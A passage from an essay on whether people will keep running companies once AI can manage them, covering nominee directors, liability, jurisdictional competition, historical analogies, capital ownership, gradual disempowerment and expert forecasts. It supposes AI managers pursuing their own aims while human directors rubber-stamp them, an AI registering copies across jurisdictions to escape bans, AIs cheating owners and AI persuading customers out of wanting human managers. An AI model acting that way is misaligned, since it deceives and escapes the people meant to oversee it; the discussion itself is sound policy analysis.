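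Making the nominee personally liable would mostly raise her fee. Suppose she charges 500 pounds a year to sign for the bakery chain, and a new law exposes her to a 1 per cent chance each year of a claim for 200,000 pounds. She will want about 2,000 pounds more a year, or she will start checking what she signs. A chain with 900,000 pounds a year left after supplies can easily pay that and keep letting the AI run the business.

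Heavier liability would encourage a human director to check a superintelligent manager's proposals more carefully, but it might not give her more control over the manager. Refusing the proposals would probably lose the company more money than signing them. A court that asked what a careful director would have done might even blame her for refusing, in which case liability would push her to obey the AI. That is tolerable only if the AI serves the company. If it has other aims, she is signing proposals she can't judge, and victims could recover no more from her than she owns.

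Audits could expose directors who do nothing. An inspector could find out how long a director spent on each decision, how often she refused to approve one, and whether she could explain the business without the AI's help. A person who signed for 1,000 companies would have about two hours a year for each. But an audit would reveal much less about a director who read everything and always agreed. Inspectors would have to decide which companies counted as autonomous, and Bayern argues that no clear line separates an autonomous company from a nearly autonomous one. They would also have to find these companies. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that governments, particularly in the United States, couldn't tell who controlled the companies they registered.

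Limits on delegation seem more promising, and company law already contains some. In Delaware corporations formed since July 1996, for example, a committee of the board can't change the company's bylaws. A legislature could reserve a list of decisions for people, such as closing a shop or merging with a rival. California's bill would do part of this for dismissals. Under such a law, a human at Andon Labs would have had to confirm the AI manager Luna's decision to dismiss a clerk for lateness, and could have looked at the reasons and disagreed.

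These limits protect human judgment only for the decisions on the list. An owner could put up with ten human decisions a year, but if the law required a person to make all 400 of the chain's daily decisions, she would have to slow the business down or pretend that a person had made them. Byrnes is therefore mostly right about laws that only require a human director, but less clearly right about laws that require a person to make a particular decision, if someone checks that this happens and the decisions are few enough for people to think about.

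### How directors could lose control without a sham

A nominal director usually knows that she is one, but human posts could also lose their importance without anyone trying to evade the law. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective by Owen Cotton-Barratt, shows how. In the story, the first companies with no human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks and aren't very successful, and their human boards do some of the managing. Over the next few years, AI takes over whole layers of management.

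In 2041, all but two small countries still require a board of human directors, and several also require human officers. People in these posts obey the law, but they ask AI to do more and more of their work. A ban on sham directors would hardly affect them, because they hand over control gradually, in steps that are each sensible on their own. A director is doing her job well when she asks an AI to summarise a 300-page report, and perhaps also when she asks it which of two reports to believe.

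In the story, the United States and the European Union respond to scandals in 2036 by making suppliers of management software liable if their services help a company break the law. The main suppliers then refuse such work, but small ones accept it. These small suppliers go bankrupt when the authorities catch a client, but their owners still expect to profit on average. This is a realistic weakness in liability rules, since a company can't pay more than it has.

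Cotton-Barratt presents the story as one possible future, not a prediction. It is most useful as a warning about what to measure, because a survey of his imaginary economy in 2041 would find people on nearly every board even though AI essentially runs most new companies.

### When jurisdictions compete for AI-run companies

In the United States, the law of the state where a company registers generally governs its internal affairs, such as who may direct it, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. Bayern therefore thinks his method needs only one willing state. LoPucki imagines an AI that registers a copy of its company in each of ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning such companies. On average, one copy would survive. If the jurisdictions decide independently, the chance that at least one allows the company is about 65 per cent with ten jurisdictions and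 over 99 per cent with fifty.

Governments also have reasons to allow companies without people at their head when other governments don't. LoPucki argues that American states compete for company registrations by loosening their rules. If a small country charged 500 dollars a year for each of 100,000 AI-run ventures, it would collect 50 million dollars a year for very little work. Missouri's Chamber of Commerce has already made a related argument, warning the state's lawmakers that their bill would discourage AI developers from investing there.

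Competition of this kind would weaken rules about directors more than rules about how companies treat people. A bakery in Los Angeles could register almost anywhere, but it would still be subject to California's employment law and food inspections, and its landlord could still enforce the lease. Bayern accepts that even a company with no members has to obey such outside regulation. A state could also refuse to let companies without human control lease premises or hold bank accounts, though Bayern thinks preventing such companies entirely would take "a fundamental overhaul of business law".

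Laws requiring human directors would be much harder to enforce on online businesses, because they can serve customers from wherever the rules are loosest. A country with such a law might keep its human-run bakeries, which have to be near their customers, but lose most of its software companies to countries without one.

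## Historical comparisons and the question of ownership

No machine has yet replaced managers as a class, so people look elsewhere for precedents, usually to farm horses, chess, or the shareholders and landlords who already live on businesses that other people run.

### Horses and tractors

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). By 1958 it had fallen by about 87 per cent, to fewer than 3.4 million. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) shows that the decline sped up. Numbers fell by 44 per cent in the two decades after 1920, and by more than 57 per cent in the eight years after 1950.

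Horses kept some of their work at first because early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could do this didn't appear until 1924. The prices of horses and feed also responded to the spread of tractors. Olmstead and Rhode think this helps explain why horses and tractors seemed to cost about the same and coexisted for decades. In Hendrickson's account of wages, people similarly stay employable because their pay falls relative to the price of compute.

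The comparison fits the economics of work well. A horse could pull as hard in 1958 as in 1918, but a tractor cut the running costs of some jobs by up to half. It also fits Smith's worry about scarce land. Horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres in 1915. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers had switched land to producing food and fibre for people.

The comparison with horses fits much less well on power. Horses couldn't own land, hold shares in tractor companies or vote for a tax on tractors. Their owners decided whether to keep them, and in 1956 nearly half of the horses and mules that left farms became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. People own the land and the machines, and in many countries they elect the government. What happened to horses is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to owners, but a better guide for people who own nothing and whose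 votes no longer count.

A machine can greatly reduce the number of people who run businesses even if it can't run one itself. Farmers ran businesses, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that without the tractor the United States would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960. The tractor let each family work more land, so the country needed fewer families to farm it. Some of the families that left farming presumably did so for better jobs.

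### Chess teams

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a chess supercomputer that played alone, and two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament.

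No single match marks when people stopped helping chess programs play better. Teams of people and programs still did well against programs alone at an event in 2014. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled one of the best programs in an ordinary game would probably have chosen a worse move. The partnership was therefore useful for perhaps 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. In correspondence chess, where players can think about a move for days, people still choose between programs' suggestions, but the best players draw so often that it is hard to tell whether their choices help.

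Chess is a counterexample to the argument that people with AI will always beat AI alone because they do now. But it is a poor guide to how long the partnership would last in business, because both chess players can see the whole board, the rules stay the same, and each game has a clear result. A bakery owner has to decide what counts as success, whether that is the largest profit or a shop that her town likes. She could still be useful for making that decision after her advice on prices had become worthless.

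People still play chess professionally because organisers hold tournaments that ban computers. Human managers have no similar protection from competition with AI unless a government or customers provide it.

### Owners who don't manage

A landlord can collect rent from a bakery without knowing how to bake, and a pension fund can hold shares in a supermarket without choosing its products. Similarly, the founder of a bakery chain who accepts that an AI would manage it better could keep ownership, let the AI run it, and live on the profits. Many owners would welcome that arrangement.

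The comparison fits in that owning a business is already separate from managing it, and the law has long supported this separation. An absentee owner's income doesn't depend on her skills.

But today's absentee owners depend on human managers, accountants, judges and police officers. When a manager cheats, someone of similar ability can usually find out, and the shareholders can hire a replacement who is about as good. No human investigator would be as capable as the AI chief executive that Patel imagines.

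Most people also own very little. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public company shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Many people who lost their jobs to AI would therefore not be absentee owners of any business.

### Why capital might matter more

Rudolf Laine, who also writes as L Rudolf L, argues that capital will matter more after AGI than it does now. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today because gifted people are rare and hard for investors to recognise, and many care more about their own project than about a salary. Small teams can therefore beat much richer rivals.

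In Laine's view, AI would remove these obstacles. Once an AI had proved excellent, anyone with enough money could rent copies of it, and the copies would work on anyone's idea. A venture capital fund could finance hundreds of AI-run start-ups without finding a human founder for any of them. This is the investor's version of Byrnes's "Everything, Inc." Laine does allow for a narrow range of futures in which AIs remain tools and founders still succeed by directing them.

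His main worry is that people without money could no longer gain power through exceptional work, as entrepreneurs, scientists and writers can now. If AI did all such work better, whoever had capital at the start would keep their advantage. He compares the best case to a much richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change anything. The argument may overstate what money could buy. Large companies with plenty of talent and cash already lose to upstarts, so a shortage of talent can't be their only problem.

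Trammell and Patel ask who would end up owning everything. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that could use the hammers themselves would remove this check on inequality.

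Income would then become about as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might reach 0.95 after full automation. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but owning one wouldn't help much, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or chips.

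Small differences in returns would also compound. Suppose a rich family has 100 times as much capital as the bakery's founder, and its fortune grows by 10 per cent a year while hers grows by 8. After a century, the family has about 626 times as much as she does. Trammell and Patel expect such differences because many of the fastest-growing firms stay private, and only large investors can buy into them.

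Today, new founders' fortunes regularly overtake old ones. In an essay about inequality, Trammell and Patel expect this to stop "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Like Byrnes, they expect AIs to start companies. In a footnote, they describe an economy in which the state owns all capital and AI entrepreneurs compete with each other. People would decide what to consume and how to vote, but would make no decisions about production.

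Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay. The first is that workers' share of income will fall to zero, and the second is that only a global, progressive tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. The first could be true without the second. Trammell and Patel accept that inequality would settle at a high level if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. For inequality to keep growing indefinitely, as they argue, some families would have to stay patient and invest well for generations, and a single extravagant heir could end a family's run of doing so.

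### How human owners could lose their share

A researcher who commented on the essay thinks AIs, not the descendants of today's rich, would end up with the capital. He credits the argument to Beren Millidge, who compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been in a perfect position to benefit when the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. Within 100 to 200 years, however, industrialists had overtaken them.

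Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories, which landowners didn't understand. They couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from small new firms that financed themselves from their profits. A landlord who leased land for a factory didn't know how much the factory would earn, so he charged too little rent and the industrialist kept the difference.

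Even small losses of ownership to newcomers add up if they keep happening. Suppose each time new firms replace old ones, the existing owners keep 99 per cent of the economy and newcomers get the rest. The original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. If existing owners keep only half each time, the original owners have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds. Faster growth would shorten the rounds.

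This doesn't contradict Laine, because capital could become more valuable while its present owners lost most of it. But Millidge's comparison has a weakness, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people who could own factories, and AIs may not be able to own anything. If they can't, the gains from a company an AI builds go to whichever people own the company, and wealth only moves from some people to others. Laws like the one proposed in Ohio would stop AIs from owning things, unless AIs got round them through Bayern's memberless companies.

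Millidge proposes preventing AIs from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently of people. He sees little direct commercial reason to build such AIs and thinks they are more likely to appear through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. He also thinks people could live much better than today while their share of the economy shrank. They would probably lose control before they lost ownership, since managers know far more about a company than its investors do.

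### An economy that serves nobody

Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) considers the extreme case of the loss of ownership. It starts with a company that makes electric car batteries. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to football.

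Alexander then replaces them one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them and a superintelligent program runs the company. Another algorithm controls the investment fund that buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies. Each change makes sense as a way to increase profit, but by the end nobody benefits from what the company does.

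In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and grow forever without anyone wanting either product.

Alexander doubts this would happen except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people and raise money from people, so anyone who follows the chain of customers or shareholders far enough should find a human. He calls people the "stockholders of last resort", though he isn't certain this is right. He worries more about long chains in which each company slightly misses what the next one wants. If 100 companies stand between a mine and a human customer, and each passes on 99 per cent of what the customer wanted, only about 37 per cent reaches the mine.

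The example also leaves out what an owner would do. A woman who owned the steel company could spend some of its profit on bread, and the loop would then serve her. The loop serves nobody only if nobody can take money out. Bayern's pair of companies that are each other's only members would meet this condition. The danger therefore comes less from automation than from companies that no person owns, which a government could forbid or tax.

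Alexander doesn't expect this future himself. He thinks superintelligence would probably arrive too suddenly for a whole economy to grow up around it.

### From lost usefulness to lost political power

As Kulveit pointed out, the bakery owner's shares depend on a government that enforces her rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why a government might stop caring about people like her even if no AI rebelled.

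They argue that people influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also have influence because companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lives on taxes from bakers' wages has a reason to keep bakers healthy and educated, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

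If AI did this work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits and use machines to police the streets. Elections might continue, but governments would risk much less by ignoring voters. Handing out the profits wouldn't solve the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich, but AI makes more and more of the decisions. The bakery's owner would receive large dividends and have little idea what her company was doing. In the absolute kind, AIs outbid people for land and energy, as Smith fears, until people struggle to meet basic needs.

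In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument from countries that depend on oil or minerals. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people earn money for them or can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by oil therefore has less reason to build schools, and one funded by AI would have hardly any.

Drago and Laine's evidence shows that a country's politics matters as much as its source of income. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has saved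 over 300,000 dollars for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but the relatively democratic ones avoided the harm.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, it sells to foreign economies that depend on human work, and its oil may run out. These are good reasons to think the comparison understates the danger. They also make it harder to draw conclusions from oil states, because no oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether.

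Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people could keep political power without being useful, because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. Many people might be able to cause serious harm with new technology, so governments would still have to take them into account.

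The researcher who commented on their essay, and who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, found this argument unconvincing. An engineered virus would kill people but do little to a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people could threaten the state, it would have a strong reason to watch them closely or keep their numbers small. This seems right, and few people would want their security to depend on how much damage they could do.

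Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an outcome much like the one Drago and Laine fear, in which human-level AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. But he considers this outcome unlikely, though very serious, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption. A long pause would give governments time to decide who should own AI and what everyone else should receive, though they might not use that time.

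### Property law and obedient AI

One reply to these worries is that property law would probably survive, because the powerful need it too. Large companies and rich investors rely on the same courts and registers as the owner of a small bakery chain. A government that seized her shares would frighten investors it wanted to attract, and Trammell and Patel show that they could shift their capital abroad quickly. If capital doubled every year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries could send all new investment to one and within a year have twice as much there as in the other.

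This protects people who can move their wealth. The owner of a bakery can't move it or the land under it, and people with no property gain nothing. Governments can also change some laws without replacing the whole system. Most Western countries abolished the fee tail, which let landowners tie an estate to their descendants, one to two centuries ago while keeping other kinds of property. Alexander suggests that AI-run companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, but they would have no obvious reason to include people in it.

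Even perfectly stable law wouldn't prevent the slow dilution that Millidge describes, because his aristocrats could lose their position without anyone taking their land.

Obedient AI would help owners more, because it could tell them things that Millidge assumes only their AI managers would know. The founder of the bakery chain could have her own AI, as capable as the one running her shops, to read the accounts, explain them to her and warn her if the manager was keeping money back. She might understand her business better than most shareholders understand theirs today. Trammell and Patel likewise expect that investors with the same budget would eventually get equally good advice from AI, although richer ones could still afford more of it.

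With such an adviser, she could leave the management to AI and still decide what the business was for. She could tell the managing AI to keep a loss-making village shop open, or take back the decisions about bread and accept a lower profit. That is about as much control as an owner who doesn't manage could hope for. This arrangement requires both AIs to be obedient, and the adviser to be good enough to catch the managing AI cheating.

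Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI obey its designers isn't enough, because governments and competing companies would have obedient AIs too. An AI that faithfully serves the owner of a bakery chain may advise her to dismiss her bakers, and one that serves a finance ministry may advise it to cut the bakers' benefits. Obedience would protect the people who give the orders, but the bakers would have to rely on their votes or on owning part of the business.

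## What experts forecast and what buyers want from people

The founder's bakers would lose their jobs only if AI could do the work for less and customers didn't mind AI doing it. Researchers have asked experts when machines will be able to do all human work, and have begun to measure how much buyers care whether a person did the work. Most of this evidence is about employees rather than the people who run companies.

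### Two dates for the same event

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

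The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any part of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

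In the latest round, the researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2042. The 2016 round had put that date at 2061, the 2022 round at 2059 and the 2023 round at 2047.

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", which means that for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. In the latest round, the date by which this was given a 50 per cent chance of happening was 56 years later, in 2098.

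The two dates, 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The gap was even larger in 2023, at about 69 years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as an example of how much a question's wording affects the answer. AI Impacts doesn't know exactly why the gap is so large. In 2023, at least, it put the two questions to different people, so nobody had to explain the contradiction. Perhaps "task" made people think of writing a report, while "occupation" made them think of all the responsibilities of a surgeon or chief executive. Someone could use the same survey to make AI-run bakeries sound either close or remote.

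The answers are also almost two years old, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample because those companies now publish less. But people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, but its forecasters volunteered for a public prediction exercise.

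The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a monthly survey about AI whose panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10 per cent. It also reports that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. These forecasts are hard to apply to running firms, because a manager could use AI for a fifth of her day and still make every decision herself.

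Surveys rarely mention superintelligence by name. The news site Cybernews asked about it in October 2026, but surveyed only 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 20.6 per cent expected it in six to ten years and 12.7 per cent thought it might take more than 25. The 5.9 per cent who said it already existed probably meant something much weaker than a system that outperforms a whole corporation.

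### What economists expect if they assume rapid progress

Byrnes and Kulveit accuse economists of failing to take very advanced AI seriously. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this charge in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking economists to assume that AI improves quickly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts they contacted completed it.

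In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can do years of research in months or days and outperform every freelance software engineer and paralegal. It can also write a prize-quality book and negotiate the contract for it. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI has to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do now, but respondents decided how quickly firms would adopt it. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average.

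| Median forecast for the United States around 2050 | Recent figure | Economists, own expectations | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Unemployment rate | About 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
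| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Annual growth of 3.5 per cent would double the economy in 20 years instead of 28. Some economists have discussed growth of around 30 per cent, which would double it in less than three years, but no group's median forecast was close to that. Unemployment rises little in these forecasts, partly because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues estimate that the workforce would have about 10 million fewer people because of AI.

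These answers partly support the charge. The economists doubted that very capable AI would arrive soon, but even when they assumed it would, they mostly predicted changes with precedents in the last century, such as the growth after the Second World War. Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham, by contrast, had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

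But the economists had considered AI. Many gave the same reason as Narayanan, that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy. The AI experts expected faster growth, but still far below 30 per cent, so the economists' training can't fully explain their low forecasts.

The scenario also falls short of superintelligence, because AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. In the model by Korinek and Suh, wages can keep rising as long as a few tasks still need people. An economist could therefore predict modest effects in this scenario and still expect enormous ones from a superintelligence.

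However, the table describes 2050, 20 years after the scenario's date of 2030. If AI could do years of research in days, it would have those two decades to learn the remaining tasks and help build more chips. Anyone who expects growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050 has to believe that something would hold it back for all that time. Slow adoption might, but it is a weaker explanation for new companies, which have no old practices to replace.

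The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the result was about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

The survey questions closest to the issue of who would run companies were about occupations, including chief executives and several kinds of managers. Respondents predicted whether employment in each would grow or shrink by 2030. The economists were most confident of growth in personal services, care and health, and they expected fewer clerks and machine operators. They were roughly divided on white-collar work, and assuming rapid progress made no clear difference. We couldn't tell from even an accurate count of managers whether they still made the decisions.

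### Why relational goods might stay scarce

In the rapid scenario, economists expect care and service work to grow from 46 to about 57 per cent of the labour force by 2050. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas gives a reason to expect this kind of shift. He argues that AI will make ordinary goods cheap, and that people will spend more of their money on a "relational sector", in which "the human aspect is part of the value". People are naturally scarce, so their involvement would stay scarce even if machines could make everything else in any quantity. Buteau's summary of his work lists teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as possible examples. Some of these jobs also fall under Restrepo's category of supplementary work, which the economy can grow without.

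Imas compares this to the movement of 40 per cent of American workers from farms to factories and offices. Velikov explains in *What Will Be Scarce?* that the argument relies both on the usual observation that services get relatively expensive when machines make other things cheaper and on people wanting more human services as they get richer.

Suppose a household has an income of 50,000 pounds and spends 40,000 on things AI can make and 10,000 on services from people. If AI cuts the price of the things it can make by 90 per cent, the household can buy the same things for 4,000 pounds and has 36,000 left over. If it spends half of that on more services from people, their share of its budget rises from 20 to 56 per cent. If it spends all of the 36,000 on more machine-made goods, the share stays at 20 per cent. But if the household earned its income from work that AI now does, it may not have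 50,000 pounds to spend.

Patel raised a different objection in 2026, when he interviewed Imas and the economist Philip Trammell. He accepted that people may want a human barista or ballerina, but argued that machines would have no reason to buy such services. People would pay one another for them and also buy goods from the machine economy, so money would leave the human economy while machines kept trading with one another. Patel therefore expected the human economy to become an ever smaller share of the total.

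Whether Patel is right depends largely on what the owners of machines do with their profits. Suppose people devote a fifth of their spending to human services. If owners receive 100 pounds in profits and spend all of it, human workers earn 25 pounds, or a fifth of all income. Owners pay them 20, and the other 5 comes from workers buying one another's services. If the owners spend only 10 pounds and put the other 90 into more machines, workers earn 2.50, or about 2 per cent of all income. If owners kept reinvesting like this, Patel's prediction would come true even if everyone liked human baristas as much as before.

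Instead of answering the objection directly, Imas said that economists have been bad at such forecasts and that it would be more useful to work out what could lead to each outcome. His example was David Ricardo, who first thought machines would benefit everyone and later feared mass unemployment. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but Imas says that employment among Americans of prime working age is now close to its record. Ricardo missed that cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on services.

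Trammell replied that nothing has yet been completely automated, if one counts the work of making the machines. This considerably weakens the comparison with Ricardo, since people always had a part in what the machines produced. Imas himself said it was "not obvious" that the money people saved would go to services, and complained that economists have no data on how consumer demand would respond.

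Even a large relational sector might be an unpleasant place to earn a living. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns compares it to "Nosedive", a television episode in which everyone tries to improve their place in a single ranking. She doesn't think scarce human presence has to lead to a single ranking. For example, a baker could be popular with people who love rye bread and unknown to everyone else.

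### What the experiments and polls measured

Imas supports his argument with experiments on why people want things. In one, he and Kristóf Madarász offered people a good and told some of them that a random group of others would not be allowed to buy it. Those who were told this were willing to pay roughly twice as much (Fortune, 2026).

Imas and Graelin Mandel later ran experiments on art. Buteau reports that exclusivity raised bids for human-made artwork by 44 per cent. Fortune adds that the increase was much smaller if AI had helped make the product, because people assumed anyone could easily reproduce it.

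The doubling and the 44 per cent increase measure how much more people pay for something when others can't have it, not how much more they pay because a person made it. The first experiment shows no advantage for human producers, because an AI-run bakery could also sell only 100 numbered loaves. The second does show an advantage for human artists, but it depends on what buyers believe. A company selling AI art could weaken it by credibly promising never to make another copy, or by hiding the AI's part in the work.

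Art is also an unusually favourable case for human producers, because many people care who painted a picture. Few care who calculated their electricity bill, and bread is probably somewhere in between. Bids for paintings are therefore a risky guide to how much extra people would pay for bread made by a human.

Polls cover many more kinds of work. For *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from a sample that matched the US population on census characteristics. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) describes the two kinds of objection they wanted to tell apart. Some people object to AI in a job because it performs badly, and object less as it improves. Others object on principle, however good the AI is.

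According to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, people are mostly comfortable with AI taking over many jobs, within limits. Riley advises firms to find out where the public most values a "personal touch", even if AI could do the work better. He warns that automating the wrong tasks could put off both employees and customers.

The same distinction applies to managers. A customer who dislikes Mona, the AI manager in Stockholm, because the café runs out of sandwiches would stop objecting if a better AI kept it stocked. But someone who thinks a machine should never fire a person would object even to a superintelligence. Only the second kind of objection could keep people in charge after superintelligence, and only if it were strong enough to affect what people bought, where they worked or how they voted.

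### Human bakers with an AI manager

A preference for bread made by people protects the baker's job much more than her boss's. Customers at Mona's café and Luna's shop can already talk to a person while an AI decides what to stock. An AI might even be the first to notice that a town wants a bakery with human staff. If Imas is right about the relational sector, nearly everyone could work in it while AIs founded and ran all the firms.

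The bakery chain would keep a human manager only if people cared who managed it. In the earlier example, an AI manager cost 50,000 pounds a year and brought in 90,000 more than a human would. A human manager on 60,000 would leave the owner 100,000 pounds a year worse off. If the chain sells a million loaves a year, customers would have to pay an extra 10 pence a loaf for human management, on top of anything they paid for human baking. Alternatively, if the chain has 25 employees, each would have to accept 4,000 pounds a year less to have a human boss.

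Some customers might pay ten pence more a loaf to have a human run the chain, since some already pay more for organic flour or a local shop. But customers can't see who sets the prices the way they can see who serves them. The chain could print its human manager's picture on every bag even if she approved whatever the AI suggested. Buyers who cared would need an inspector to check that she made the decisions herself. Lawmakers face the same difficulty with nominal directors.

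Human management is safest where customers pay for one person's judgment. Diners may choose a restaurant because they want to eat what its chef finds interesting, and patients may choose a therapist with her own practice for the way she works. In such businesses, the person customers want also makes the main decisions. An AI could still negotiate the lease, set the prices and do the accounts without customers minding. But if diners found out that it also wrote the menu, they might feel cheated.

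These businesses would also have trouble growing, because one chef can cook for only so many people. An owner who wanted 800 restaurants would need 800 chefs, and an AI could manage them. Relational demand might therefore support many small human-run businesses, but it gives little reason to expect human-run chains or conglomerates.

### Whether the preference would survive

Poll respondents don't have to pay for what they say they prefer, so someone may say that a person should always run the local bakery and then buy a cheaper loaf from an AI-run one across the road. Bids in an experiment are better evidence if people have to pay them, but paying extra for one picture is easier than paying extra for bread every week.

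Poll respondents also answer based on their experience of current AI and their current incomes. A much richer household might be willing to pay the extra 10 pence. But many people grew attached to GPT-4o, which was only a chatbot, and a child who had learned to read with a patient AI teacher might not see why teaching needed a person. Opinions could change in either direction, and we can't predict which from a poll taken in 2025 or 2026.

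If buyers' preferences can change, as Kulveit points out, AI could also change them deliberately. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that in experiments AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. Portfolio reports that 77 per cent of researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey considered large-scale manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern. A superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive than the systems in those experiments. If customers are willing to pay 10 pence a loaf to keep a human manager, an AI-run rival would profit from talking them out of it.

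A rival with human bakers would have a different incentive, because it could charge more if customers valued bread made by a person. It might encourage that preference while suggesting that management was a dull technical matter. Customers could then come to care more about who baked their bread and stop caring whether a person managed the business.

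## How the assumption shapes policy and strategy

If customers will pay to keep people in charge of bakeries, a government has good reason to teach people how to run them. If AI will run every bakery whatever customers prefer, spending the training money on shares in the bakeries for people would do more good. And if a superintelligence might take the bakeries from their owners, the government should first decide whether to let anyone build it. The plans that AI companies and economists published in 2026 rely on these expectations to different degrees, and not always explicitly.

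### Helping workers start companies

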